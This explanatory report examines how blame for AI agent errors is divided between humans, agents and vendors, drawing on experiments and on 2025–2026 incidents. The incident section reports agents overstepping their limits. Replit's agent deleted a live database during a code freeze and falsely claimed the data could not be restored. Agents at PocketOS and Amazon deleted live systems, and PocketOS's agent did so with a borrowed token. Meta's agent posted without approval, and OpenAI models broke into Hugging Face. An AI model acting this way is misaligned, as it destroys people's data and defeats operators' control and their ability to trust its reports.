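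Nyilasy and colleagues regard an even split as the reasonable answer, because the story gave no reason to blame either teammate. But participants may have assumed that an employee who works with an AI is supposed to check it, as many employers' policies require. In that case, the employee's extra points would reflect a failure to check the AI, even if the AI made the original mistake.

### Setting the goal and carrying it out

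An operator is involved before the error, but may have told the agent only what to achieve. In their story about hacked bank accounts, Carro and Lagnado varied how much the user and the AI each decided. When the user ordered the hacking, the AI got 47 points for blame and the user got 87. When the user asked only for money and the AI chose to hack, the AI got 74 and the user 50. Letting the AI choose the goal as well barely changed the scores, which were 73 for the AI and 49 for the user.

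They then swapped the roles, so an AI gave the instructions and a human did the hacking. Different participants judged the swapped versions, which allows a comparison of a human and an AI in the same role.

| Role in the story | Blame when a human has the role | Blame when an AI has the role |
|---|---|---|
| Orders the other to hack | 87 | 57 |
| Hacks on the other's orders | 87 | 47 |
| Asks the other only to make money | 50 | 26 |
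| Chooses to hack in order to make money | 94 | 74 |

For each role, participants blamed a human 20 to 40 points more than an AI. Blame also depended on the role itself. If the instruction was only to make money, the party that chose to hack got most of the blame, even when that party was the AI.

An operator who tells the agent to pay invoices promptly has asked only for a result, so these scores suggest that the agent would get more of the blame than the operator. The comparison is loose, however, because the user who ordered the hacking intended a crime, while nobody in the invoice case meant any harm. That intent may explain the 87 points just as well as the AI's limited freedom does.

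Two more of the experiments added parties to the story. In one, the AI's developer had skipped security tests that could have revealed the problem. Participants then blamed the user less, while their view of the AI hardly changed. In the other, the researchers described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. When the AI chose to hack, this description alone lowered the user's blame from 50 points to 28. Participants rated each party on a separate scale, so they could blame one party without blaming another less. The accounts-payable agent may well have two such components from different vendors, and an operator could benefit if a manager knew that.

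### Perceived autonomy

Many of these results make sense if people blame an AI more when it seems to act on its own. The World Economic Forum's *We blame robots for work accidents when they're autonomous* describes an experiment in which 164 people read about workplace accidents involving a human and a robot. They usually blamed the human if the human was operating the robot, but usually blamed the robot if it was autonomous and the human was only monitoring it. Stedtler and Leventi give a less stark summary of the same experiment, in which the autonomous robot got almost as much blame as the human, while the robot without autonomy got about as much as the surroundings. Stuart and Kneer's *Playing the Blame Game with Robots*, a study of 347 participants, found signs that blame moves from the user to the AI as the AI becomes more sophisticated.

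Participants blamed the human monitors less in the robot accidents than in the car crashes, where they blamed the human clearly more than the machine even when the machine was driving. This may be because the monitoring driver had an explicit duty to intervene and did not. If so, describing the agent as autonomous would do little to reduce the blame on a reviewer whose job is to approve payments.

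Nyilasy and colleagues tested the idea in their second study by asking how much autonomy each teammate had. Participants thought the employee had more autonomy relative to an AI than relative to a human colleague. In a statistical analysis, this perception accounted for about 5 of the 12 extra points of responsibility, leaving about 7 unexplained. The 5 points are uncertain because participants answered the autonomy questions after assigning responsibility, and some may have described the employee as free to decide in order to justify their blame.

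Researchers disagree about whether seeming to have a mind also affects how much blame an AI receives. Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, found in three studies that people who see humanlike mental qualities in an AI blame it more for wrongdoing. Nyilasy and colleagues asked participants whether the teammate could tell right from wrong, understand feelings, remember things and make plans. The AI scored lower than the human colleague, but the difference did not explain why participants held the human more responsible. They conclude that people in a workplace care more about what an AI's role allows it to decide than about what it can think. Tok, Powell and Guellaï (2026), in *A systematic review of moral agency in artificial agents*, reviewed 36 studies and concluded that humanlike behavior and cultural context can both lead people to see a machine as a moral agent.

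### What people believe about AI

Blame also depends on who is judging. In *Who Is Responsible When Human-AI Collaboration Fails?* (Gonzalez, Amo and Smith, 2026), 48 participants read about a human analyst who worked with an AI system. Those who believed more strongly that automation performs perfectly put less blame on the analyst and more on the AI. Participants who rated themselves as more expert in AI also blamed the AI more, but only after reading about an error.

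People who believe in automation seem to judge it most harshly when it fails. This result comes from only 48 participants and could easily change in a larger study. Franklin and colleagues found a similar but weak pattern among people who trusted automated cars. If the pattern holds in companies, the finance manager who was most enthusiastic about the agent might be the quickest to blame it for the duplicate, and the most lenient toward the reviewer.

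People also judge an AI as a member of a group. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) reports two preregistered experiments that tested whether misconduct by one AI or one human affects attitudes toward others of the same kind. The first, with 720 participants, found that misconduct by one AI does affect attitudes toward other AIs, and the researchers describe the result as a double standard against AI. A company that has just lost 48,000 dollars to one agent may therefore become suspicious of the agent that answers its customers, even if a different vendor sells it, whereas few managers would distrust the sales team because a clerk in accounts payable made a mistake.

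Designers often give voice assistants female voices and service roles, and the philosophers Stedtler and Leventi argue that people may bring stereotypes about women to their judgments of a machine's errors. In one experiment they discuss, male participants preferred apologetic assistants with female voices to those with male voices, and they interrupted the assistants more often than women did. Stedtler and Leventi worry that these habits carry over to human colleagues, so that members of a disadvantaged group get more of the blame, or more of the work of repairing a machine's mistake. They argue for this possibility and call for research on it, but they have not shown that it happens in workplaces.

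They also point out that people tend to demand less evidence before blaming an outsider. An AI agent does not object when accused, so a manager can blame it without much evidence.

### Why the results differ

Participants blamed the car more than the human in the study by Franklin and colleagues, which asked about a driver who was alone. Participants in the study by Awad and colleagues blamed the human more when human and machine had both made mistakes, so the two findings may not conflict. Awad and colleagues also included a car that drove itself without any human driver, which got 76 points of blame. A machine that made the same mistake while a human was supposed to watch got 60, and a machine that watched and failed to correct a human driver got 49. The invoice agent would probably attract more blame if it paid suppliers without any review.

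The effect of severity is less clear. Stojilović and colleagues cite earlier research in which people blamed self-driving cars more than human drivers, especially when the outcome was severe, but they did not vary severity themselves. In the bank-loan studies, a wrong file number that made another team work overtime produced nearly the same scores as falsified client records. Physical injury may make people judge machines more harshly in a way that paperwork errors do not. The loan experiments are probably the better guide to errors such as duplicate invoices, which do not physically injure anyone.

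Results also depend heavily on which parties a study asks about. Stojilović and colleagues asked participants how much they blamed the company behind the taxi as well as the car or driver. The company got 68 points when the car drove itself and 35 when a human drove. The self-driving car's programmer got 71 points and its manufacturer 66, while the human driver's instructor got 21. The injured driver in the other car also got slightly more blame when the taxi drove itself (26 points against 21).

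By the end, participants blamed the self-driving car and the human driver equally, but they still blamed the organization behind the car about twice as much. A study that measured blame only for the car and the driver would have missed this. Awad and colleagues found that people gave a car and the company that designed it similar ratings, and they raise the possibility that participants who blame a machine have its maker in mind.

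In the bank-loan studies, participants could divide responsibility only between the employee and the teammate. They could not name the bank, the vendor or the manager who put the two together, so any responsibility they withheld from the AI went to the employee. The version with two human employees had the same restriction, so the result still means something, but some of the extra 7 to 14 points might have gone to the bank if participants had been able to choose it.

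### From online participants to managers

Most of these participants were members of online panels who judged imaginary cases for a small payment. Nyilasy and colleagues did not preregister their studies, meaning they did not publicly commit to their hypotheses and analysis beforehand. They found the same pattern in four studies, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but all four used imagined loan teams at a bank. They acknowledge that they measured what people say about responsibility, not whether anyone would accept or impose a penalty.

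The sample can change the size of an effect considerably. Awad and colleagues presented one version of their crash stories as realistic newspaper articles, and participants assigned the human about 11 points more blame than the machine. When they repeated the study with a representative sample of 2,000 Americans, the gap fell to less than 3 points, though 33 of 40 demographic groups still blamed the human more. Franklin and colleagues argue that even small gaps matter, because news coverage and conversation can turn a slight majority view into a settled opinion.

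Individual answers also vary more when an AI is involved. In the loan study with falsified records, answers were about twice as spread out with an AI teammate as with a human one. If the answers followed a bell curve, roughly a quarter of participants gave the employee less than half the responsibility when the teammate was an AI. The one manager who judges an employee could hold a view anywhere in that range.

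Awad and colleagues note that research disagrees about how well answers to hypothetical cases match real life, and that the differences mostly concern how people themselves would act and less often how they judge others. A manager who decides that the reviewer was careless is judging someone else, much as the participants did, but issuing a warning or dismissing the reviewer is an act with consequences for the reviewer and the department. The experiments are more informative about the judgment than about the act. Participants who accepted responsibility for an imaginary loan also had no job to lose, yet they gave themselves only 56 points with an AI teammate, while other participants gave another employee in the same position 64.

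Managers who investigate an error also know more about it than study participants do. Participants stopped placing extra blame on the self-driving car once they had seen the evidence, so a careful inquiry might remove some of a manager's initial bias against an agent. A manager who assigns fault on the day of the loss is more like a participant who has not yet seen the evidence.

Experiments with working managers and mock jurors come closer to real decisions, but participants in any of these studies can blame a company without facing consequences themselves. A manager who chose the agent and set its payment limit would share that blame.

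## Does calling the agent an employee change who is held responsible?

Most of the blame experiments used members of online panels. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) instead recruited working managers and gave them a task from their own jobs, checking someone else's documents before signing off. Every manager got the same documents, but some were told that an AI tool had drafted them, some an AI employee, and some a human employee. On average, the label made no clear difference, but it seemed to matter to managers whose companies already list AI agents on their organizational charts. Those managers found fewer errors in an AI employee's drafts than in an AI tool's, and felt less accountable for them.

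### Agents on the organizational chart

In 2024 the software company Lattice announced that it would onboard, train and manage AI "employees" like human staff, but it withdrew part of the plan after criticism (Rogelberg, 2026, *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*). Between April and June 2026, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all released tools for managing teams of agents, many of which they advertise as digital colleagues (O'Donnell, 2026, *AI agents are not your "coworkers"*).

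Wiles and colleagues first surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources and finance. Twenty-three percent said their company lists AI agents on its organizational or workflow charts, and 31 percent said its leaders present AI as an employee or teammate, as Krass reports in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*. The researchers recruited through a commercial network of experts, so the percentages may not hold for companies in general. The 23 percent could also include companies whose agents appear only in a workflow diagram, without a job title or a boss.

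Organizations often present AI as both a tool and a teammate. Among managers whose companies list agents on organizational charts, 76 percent said their organization presents AI as a tool and 51 percent said it presents AI as a teammate.

In an example close to the invoice case, the researchers imagine an accounts-payable agent called Heath Ledger, with a job description and monthly performance reviews. It matches invoices to purchase orders and recommends whether to pay, but a human manager must approve any payment. The experiment tests whether the manager checks the work differently because the agent has a name and a place on the org chart.

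### The experiment

About a week after the survey, 857 of the managers came back for the experiment, and 813 remained after the researchers dropped 44 who failed an attention check. Each had 20 minutes to review five documents containing planted errors, which were job descriptions for human resources managers and budget documents for finance managers. The draft paper dates the experiment to January 2025, but that is apparently a mistake, because the public registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), lists it for January 9 to 16, 2026.

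Finance managers in the AI-tool group read that they had drafted the budgets with an AI tool they had only recently started using. In the AI-employee group, the drafter was "ALEX-3", a direct report who had joined the team six months earlier and appeared on the department's chart. The human employee, "Alex", had the same six months, reporting line and place on the chart. The two AI descriptions therefore differed in more than a name. A manager might check ALEX-3 less closely than a new tool because it had been on the team for six months, though the same would apply to Alex.

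The researchers measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of a manager's flagged passages that were errors, and recall is the share of all errors that the manager flagged. F1 is twice their product divided by their sum. If the documents contain 20 errors and a manager flags 10 passages, 7 of them correctly, precision is 0.70, recall is 0.35 and F1 is about 0.47. Flagging everything wouldn't raise the score much, because precision would fall sharply.

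The researchers next measured escalation, meaning whether managers asked for someone else to review the documents again. When asking had no stakes, 98 percent of the AI-tool group did so, so their answers revealed almost nothing. The researchers then changed the rules so that managers who asked for another review gained three reward tickets if they had caught fewer than half the errors and lost three if they had caught more than half. Managers who declined kept the tickets they had. Under these rules, only about 45 percent asked for a review.

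Finally, managers answered the question "Who do you hold accountable for these documents?" by dividing 100 points among themselves, their team, the AI system, the organization's leadership and anyone else. When they answered, nothing had gone wrong yet and they had not learned which errors they had missed, whereas participants in the scenario studies of blame already knew about the harm.

### The results

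Across all 813 managers, the label had no statistically significant effect on any of the main measures. Accuracy averaged 48 out of 100 in the AI-tool group and was within half a point of that in the ALEX-3 and Alex groups. Given the margin of error, the AI-employee label could have lowered average accuracy by about 4 points at most. Managers kept 59 of the 100 accountability points when the drafter was a tool, 58 when it was ALEX-3 and 56 when it was Alex.

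About a quarter of managers in the AI-tool and human-employee groups could not correctly say afterwards who had drafted the documents, compared with about a tenth in the AI-employee group. These mistakes would make any real difference between the groups harder to detect.

The results look quite different for managers whose companies list agents on organization charts. In the table, the figure for each other label is the AI-tool group's average plus that label's estimated effect.

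| Managers whose companies list AI agents on charts | AI tool | AI employee (ALEX-3) | Human employee (Alex) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in finding errors (F1, out of 100) | 44 | 37 | 49 |
| Asked for another review when it could cost them | 50% | 72% | 36% |
| Accountability points to themselves | 51 | 42 | 57 |
| Accountability points to the AI system | 19 | 27 | 0 |
| Accountability points to their team | 21 | 24 | 28 |

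Managers in this subgroup were least accurate and asked for help most often when the drafter was ALEX-3. The estimates moved in the opposite direction for Alex, so the word "employee" alone cannot explain the drop in accuracy. Managers seem to have treated the AI employee as neither a tool nor a subordinate.

Even so, the label was a smaller problem than managers' poor checking overall. In this subgroup, managers found about 37 of every 100 planted errors when the drafter was called a tool and about 30 when it was called ALEX-3. If the invoice reviewer did no better, the duplicate would probably get through whatever the company called its agent.

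The size of the drop varies a little between accounts. It is 16 percent in the March 2026 draft, which the researchers marked as preliminary, and 17 percent in a newer version that Heil (2026) discusses in the blog post *Putting AI on the Org Chart*. The Harvard Business Review article *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, 2026) gives 18 percent.

More importantly, several accounts leave out the subgroup. The Boston Consulting Group (BCG), where three of the paper's four authors work, presents the finding as applying to more than 1,200 managers. O'Donnell and Rogelberg also apply it to everyone in the experiment. The researchers were more careful in their abstract for the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *IDE Lunch Seminar with Emma Wiles* (2026), which reports little evidence of any effect at companies without agents on their org charts.

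### How much weight the subgroup can carry

If the survey's 23 percent also applied to those who finished, the subgroup had about 190 managers, or a little over 60 per label. In groups that small, a few careless reviewers could move an average by several points.

The proper test is whether the AI-employee label had a different effect in companies that list agents on their org charts than in other companies. The difference was 8 points for accuracy, with a confidence interval from just under 1 point to 16. It was 25 points for escalation, which would appear by chance less than once in 200 tries. For accountability, the difference was 10 points for the manager's own share and 7 for the AI's. These would appear by chance about 6 and 7 times in 100, respectively, so neither meets the usual threshold of 5.

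Researchers who compare enough subgroups will eventually find one with an effect, but they can guard against this by naming the subgroup in advance. The public part of the registration does not mention organizational charts or the division of 100 points, and the full analysis plan is not public. Heil writes that the split by charts was not the main comparison the researchers had registered.

Other facts support the finding. The researchers asked about charts a week before the experiment, so the labels could not have influenced the answers. They also had a reason to expect the pattern, since people may take "AI employee" as a joke if their company has none but as an ordinary job if it does. All the measures moved in the direction the researchers predicted, but this is weaker support than it seems because the same 190 or so people produced all of them.

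The escalation result is therefore fairly solid, and the accuracy result is plausible but imprecise. The shift in accountability, which bears most directly on who is held responsible, is the least certain of the three.

### Are companies with agents on their charts simply different?

The researchers assigned the labels at random, so differences between companies can't explain why managers in the subgroup treated ALEX-3 and the tool differently. But those differences could explain why the effect appeared only in companies that list agents on their charts, since the charts weren't assigned at random. Managers who reported agents on charts were more likely to work for companies with more than 10,000 employees (31 percent, compared with 17 percent of the other managers), to use AI every week, and to have a boss who encouraged it.

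Wiles and colleagues checked three of these differences by comparing managers who used AI daily with those who did not, technology companies with companies in other industries, and companies above and below 1,000 employees. None of these comparisons reproduced the drop in accuracy or the rise in escalation.

In companies with fewer than 1,000 employees, the AI-employee label moved about 6 accountability points from the manager to the AI, while in larger companies it changed little. Companies with agents on their org charts tend to be large, so size cannot explain the main result. The shift in smaller companies may not depend on org charts at all, though it may also be a chance result of running several comparisons.

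The draft includes no similar check for rank. In the survey, 43 percent of respondents who reported agents on organization charts were managers rather than directors or executives, compared with 30 percent of other respondents. Junior managers may be more used to passing a doubtful document up to someone else, which would look much like the effect the researchers attribute to the charts. A company could test whether the charts cause the effect by adding agents to the charts of randomly chosen departments and comparing how well each department checks the agents' work.

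### Feeling responsible and having to answer

Wiles and colleagues explain their results by how managers see their own part in the work. People who use a tool regard the result as theirs and check it because their name is on it, while people who supervise an employee regard the result as partly someone else's. Wiles said in HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* that if you started "calling your spreadsheet Steve," people might come to believe that Steve had made the mistake. Krass reports that one manager the researchers interviewed described colleagues asking, when something went wrong, why an agent named Kevin had made a mistake.

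With a human employee, this way of thinking does little harm, because the company can still make the employee answer for the error. With an agent, it leaves what the researchers call an accountability wedge, a gap between who people feel is responsible and who can be made to answer. Another manager told them that nobody would penalize the AI or withhold its bonus, but that the error was "not on you as a human" either. If everyone in a department thinks that way, nobody takes responsibility for the 48,000 dollars until a senior manager asks who approved the payment.

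The human-employee group fits this explanation only partly. If managers relax whenever they think they are supervising someone, they should also have relaxed with Alex. Instead, managers in the subgroup kept 57 points for themselves, 6 more than with the tool, and checked somewhat better. Perhaps managers expect to answer for the people who report to them but have not yet learned to expect the same for an agent. Or, as Wiles suggests in the HCAMag interview, they may assume that the company tested ALEX-3 before assigning it to them. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

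The extra requests for review can also be interpreted in more than one way. Wiles describes the managers as "kicking it down the road", and Kropp told Rogelberg that they were passing the buck and making work for colleagues. According to the newer version of the paper, asking for another review also leaves a record that the manager did not sign off alone, which may reduce the manager's blame later.

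But most managers had caught fewer than half of the errors, so under the ticket rule asking for help was usually the right decision. An appendix to the draft reports the share of managers whose choice matched how well they had done. In companies with agents on charts, that share was about 17 percentage points higher with ALEX-3 than with the tool. The managers who asked for help may have been avoiding responsibility, but they may equally have known that they had checked badly. The researchers did not observe the further review, so nobody knows whether it would have caught the errors the managers missed.

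The results suggest that if the agent in the invoice case had a name and a title, the reviewer might look less closely at the two lines for 48,000 dollars and feel less responsible for approving them. The experiment did not study whom the company would discipline, and the label might not change that.

Wiles and colleagues recommend naming a person who is accountable for each agent, though they do not tell companies to keep agents off their org charts. *Here's what the AI-native org chart could look like* (Stoller, 2026) describes a chart that would help with this. Paul Cheek, a professor at MIT, proposes replacing reporting lines with a map of which people and agents can use which systems and spend from which budgets. Where an ordinary chart would show only that the accounts-payable agent reports to the finance manager, Cheek's would also show that it can spend 50,000 dollars at a time. Cheek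 has built a prototype but has not found a company that uses such a chart.

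## Whom did organizations blame in real incidents?

Organizations rarely say publicly whom they blamed for an AI agent's error. Most of the exceptions from 2025 and 2026 became public because a customer posted about the damage or an employee talked to a reporter. Unlike participants in the blame experiments, the people who assigned fault in these cases had customers, products and reputations to protect.

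### Replit and the code freeze

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the business software community SaaStr, was trying out Replit, a service whose AI agent builds apps from requests in plain English. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change a live system, but the agent deleted the app's database. According to SaaStr, the database held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

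The agent had clear rules. One read "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission", Tom's Hardware reports, and SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters. After the deletion, the agent told Lemkin that he could not restore the data. He tried anyway and succeeded, according to Nolan's *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (2025).

Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, did not blame Lemkin. According to NDTV (2025), he called the deletion "Unacceptable and should never be possible" and promised a refund and a postmortem. Within days, Replit began giving each app separate databases for development and live use, so that the agent could not reach customers' data while it was building. It also improved its restore function, gave the agent access to the documentation on restoring data, and announced a planning mode in which users can discuss changes without the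 agent making any. According to Replit's later documentation, the agent reads live data through a read-only copy.

Others did fault Lemkin. The Stack mocked his "blithe acceptance" of the agent's claim that the data was gone. In its account, SaaStr asked "Our fault?" and explained that the team had never imagined that the test and live versions shared a database. Lemkin told Nolan that he would now challenge such a claim, knowing how often AI makes false statements.

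Replit's changes did more to limit the damage its agent can do than to make it follow instructions. An agent without access to live data can do less harm, but it can still ignore an instruction. SaaStr writes that enforcing a real code freeze was impossible on Replit and doubts that the planning mode solves this.

### Amazon's cost tool

In mid-December 2025, Cost Explorer, a tool that Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers use to track their cloud spending, failed for 13 hours in mainland China. In February 2026, the Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, change the system, and that Kiro had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment". According to GeekWire, a senior AWS employee told the newspaper that this outage and another were "small but entirely foreseeable".

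Amazon responded with a blog post that attributed the interruption to "user error" and "not AI". It said someone had misconfigured a role, meaning a set of access permissions, and argued that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or with none. It said it had since added numerous safeguards but named only one, mandatory peer review for access to live systems. The two sides also disagreed about the other outage, which an AWS spokesperson told GeekWire had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

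Amazon does not deny in its post that Kiro deleted the environment, so the dispute is mainly about which cause deserves the blame. The misconfigured role explains why Kiro could delete a live system but not why it did. Amazon's argument is still reasonable, because whoever sets an agent's permissions decides how much damage it can do, as the finance manager did with the invoice agent's payment limit. But by that reasoning, the fault lies with the people who grant and check access, who may not be the engineers who started Kiro, and "user error" could refer to either group.

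### Meta's forum answer

In March 2026, an engineer at Meta used an in-house AI agent to analyze a technical question a colleague had posted on an internal forum. The agent posted its answer there without the engineer's approval. An employee followed the advice, which was wrong, and for almost two hours engineers could see sensitive company and user data they had no permission to access. Meta classified the incident as Sev 1, its second-highest severity level, according to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*.

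A Meta spokesperson told The Verge that nobody had mishandled user data and that the agent "took no action aside from providing a response to a question". The spokesperson said the employee knew the answer came from a bot, and that nothing would have happened if the engineer who acted on it had "known better, or did other checks". In *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta*, Landymore describes this as shifting the blame to human error.

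The spokesperson's account holds only if posting to a forum does not count as an action. If the agent had shown its answer only to the engineer who asked for it, that engineer could have checked it before anyone else saw it. If a human colleague had posted the wrong advice without permission, Meta could have questioned both that colleague and the employee who followed the advice. Because an agent posted it, only the employee who followed it was left to criticize.

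Meta has not published the facts needed to judge whether that engineer was careless. A competent colleague might also have trusted the answer if the agent was usually right and few people checked its answers. The answer was labeled as written by a bot, which makes the engineer's mistake harder to excuse, but the label did not show how often the bot was wrong. The press reports do not mention any change that Meta made afterwards.

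### Amazon's store

Amazon's retail website had four severe incidents in one week in early March 2026. In the worst, shoppers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts for about six hours, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the site's infrastructure, asked engineers to attend a weekly meeting that is normally optional.

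The briefing note for Amazon's engineering meeting described a "trend of incidents", according to the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*. The factors it listed included "Gen-AI assisted changes" and a new use of generative AI for which Amazon had not fully established safeguards. Treadwell wrote that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off AI-assisted changes. Roytburg, citing the Financial Times, which saw both versions of the note, writes that someone deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting.

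Amazon published a second rebuttal, saying that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer had followed wrong advice that the tool took from an outdated internal wiki. Roytburg quotes Amazon as calling the tool "an agent", while the posted statement calls it "an AI tool". Amazon called the cause "unrelated to AI" and said its systems had allowed "an engineering team user error" to have a broader impact than it should have.

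Amazon therefore faulted the engineering team for the error and its own systems for letting it spread, but not the tool that had supplied the wrong advice. If a colleague had read the old wiki page and passed on the same advice, few managers would say the cause was unrelated to that colleague. They might be lenient because the colleague had relied on the company's own documentation, and then ask who should have updated the page.

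Accounts of what changed also differ. Amazon said it had updated its internal guidance and denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. Business Insider, citing internal documents, reported a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 systems that directly affect shoppers. According to NDTV, engineers working on those systems had to get two reviews and document their changes before releasing them. Amazon's denial could be literally true if these rules applied to all changes, whether or not engineers used AI. The denial is harder to reconcile with a briefing note that required senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes.

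Some Amazon engineers named job cuts as another cause, telling the Financial Times that the cuts had left their units with more urgent incidents each day. Amazon, which had cut 16,000 corporate jobs in January, disputes that the cuts led to more outages. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, points out that mandatory review needs the kind of staff Amazon has been laying off.

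### PocketOS and the token

PocketOS sells software that car rental companies use to manage reservations and payments. On April 24, 2026, it was using Cursor, an AI coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, in a staging environment (a test copy of the system). When the agent hit a login problem, it found an access token, a kind of password for software, in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data.

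In nine seconds, an AI agent deleted the volume that held PocketOS's live data. Crane, the company's founder, describes the consequences in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The newest backup he could use was three months old, and the next morning people arrived to collect cars when the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct them from payment histories, calendars and emails.

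When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it cited two rules. One, written in capitals with an expletive, was never to guess. The other was never to run "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user explicitly asked. Crane writes that these rules match Cursor's documented instructions and PocketOS's own project rules.

Read literally, the second rule did not cover the deletion, because the agent deleted the volume with a request to Railway rather than with Git, a program for tracking versions of code. A human contractor who knew that rule would hardly have concluded that deleting a customer database was allowed, and the rule against guessing applied anyway.

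Despite the "confession" in the title, Crane mostly blames the vendors, and he contacted lawyers. Cursor advertised protections against destructive actions, and he had paid for its most capable model, so he rejects in advance any reply that he should have used a better one. He considers Railway's failures arguably worse because they affected all its customers. Its API deleted volumes without asking for confirmation, and Railway stored backups in the same volume as the data. Crane had created the token only to manage web addresses and did not know that it could delete anything.

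Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that many users on X blamed user error because PocketOS had chosen to give critical work to an agent. Readers at Tom's Hardware asked why anyone would let an agent delete volumes or use one so close to live data. By Crane's account, he did not knowingly give the agent permission to delete a volume, but the token was in a file that the agent could read.

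Crane had written that every Railway token had full powers, which would put the fault in Railway's design. Railway gave its version in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Abdelwahab says that Railway offered several levels of access and that PocketOS picked the wrong token, one with the broadest access. He partly excuses PocketOS by conceding that the steps for creating a token did not make the choice obvious.

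Abdelwahab also argues that people know why they are running a command and usually stop and ask for help when they realize they have made a mistake, while an agent tends to keep going. That may be true in general, but a hurried employee can also delete the wrong volume, and until that week Railway's interface would have deleted it just as quickly.

Railway recovered the data in about two days. It changed the interface to delay deletions by 48 hours, as its website already did for volumes, and promised to review how users choose a token's level of access. When Tom's Hardware published *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026), it had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the loss.

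### Taking some of the blame

Alexey Grigorev, an engineer, by contrast, blamed himself for a similar loss. He was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to update a website when it began deleting the live site, including a database with years of course data. A setup mistake on a new laptop had left the automation unable to tell which system was real. Grigorev recovered the data with help from AWS and wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent", Nolan reported in March 2026. Users can set Claude Code to ask before certain actions, and Grigorev said he had removed safety checks by letting it make and carry out the changes itself.

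In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI attributes the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, both to misaligned behavior by its models and to its own failure to apply the safeguards on its public products to internal tests. The company adds that it was slow to escalate warning signs that staff had seen in May.

### The incidents compared

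| Incident | What the agent did | Whom or what the organization named as at fault | What it then changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Deleted a customer's live database during a code freeze and wrongly said he could not restore it | Replit's own product | Separate live databases, easier restoring, a planning mode |
| Amazon's Cost Explorer, December 2025 | Deleted and recreated a live environment, according to the Financial Times | A user error in setting permissions | Mandatory peer review for access to live systems, other safeguards it did not name |
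| Meta, March 2026 | Posted wrong advice on an internal forum without approval | The engineer who followed the advice | No change reported |
| Amazon's store, March 2026 | Gave an engineer wrong advice from an outdated wiki | The engineering team, and systems that let the error spread | Updated guidance, and reportedly two reviews per change on 335 systems |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Deleted live customer data using a token from an unrelated file | PocketOS named Cursor and Railway; Railway named the agent, an overly broad token and its own interface | Railway now delays deletions by 48 hours |
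| OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026 | Broke into Hugging Face's systems | The models' behavior and OpenAI's missing safeguards | More isolation and monitoring, more alignment training |

### Does the named fault match the change?

If an organization has named the whole cause of an error, its remedy should address that cause and need not go much further. Replit blamed its product and changed it. OpenAI blamed its models and its safeguards, and says it is working on both.

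Amazon's explanations fit its remedies less well. After the December incident, it required peer review for access to live systems, a rule that affects engineers who had done nothing wrong. If the misconfigured role had been the whole problem, Amazon could have corrected it and coached whoever set it up. After the March outages, it publicly described one engineering team's error as "unrelated to AI", but its internal rules reportedly required two reviews for every change to 335 systems.

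Amazon's changes to its systems don't prove that it was wrong about the cause. A company that writes blameless postmortems will change its systems after a purely human slip too, and Amazon says it reviews incidents this way whatever their effect on customers. But Amazon also argued that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. Under the substitution test, that points to the engineers' working conditions, which Amazon changed. Its argument and its remedy both count against "user error" as a complete explanation.

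Railway's title names the customer's AI first, but the company changed its own interface, one of Crane's main complaints. Meta's case doesn't allow the same comparison between what a company said and what it changed. If Meta believes its spokesperson's account, it should teach engineers to check the agent's advice. If it thinks the unapproved post mattered more, it should make the agent wait for approval before posting.

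None of these organizations presented better instructions to the agent as its main remedy. Replit's and PocketOS's agents already had explicit rules, so adding another would have been hard to defend to an angry customer. Amazon came closest by updating its guidance, though apparently for staff rather than the agent.

Suppose the company in the invoice case announces that its reviewer missed the duplicate, then sets its software to hold any second payment of the same amount to the same supplier. The reviewer could fairly argue that the new check shows the company had relied on a person for something software could do better. The manager could reply that the reviewer was still supposed to look. Both can be right, but a public statement that mentions only the reviewer doesn't tell readers that the software lacked this check.

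Amazon and Meta faulted their own employees. Replit and Railway, whose incidents involved customers, were more careful about assigning blame. Masad didn't criticize Lemkin, and Abdelwahab softened his point about PocketOS's token by admitting that Railway's form was unclear. A vendor that blames a customer may lose that customer and others who are watching, while an employee rarely contradicts an employer in public. These are too few cases to establish a rule, but the pattern is consistent with the finding that people demand less evidence before blaming someone of low status.

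The Amazon cases also differ from Three Mile Island, where the press emphasized human error. In 2026, reporters named the AI tool in their headlines, and Amazon objected that a person was at fault. Amazon's account still put the engineers in something like a moral crumple zone, but the press did not help put them there.

### When people suspected AI first

Over about a week in November 2026, airlines grounded flights, emails did not arrive and bank transactions failed. Many Americans suspected AI before anyone had explained the failures. On November 17, Fortune ran a headline saying that the Trump White House was starting to admit that bank accounts and airline tickets were "under attack from rogue AI".

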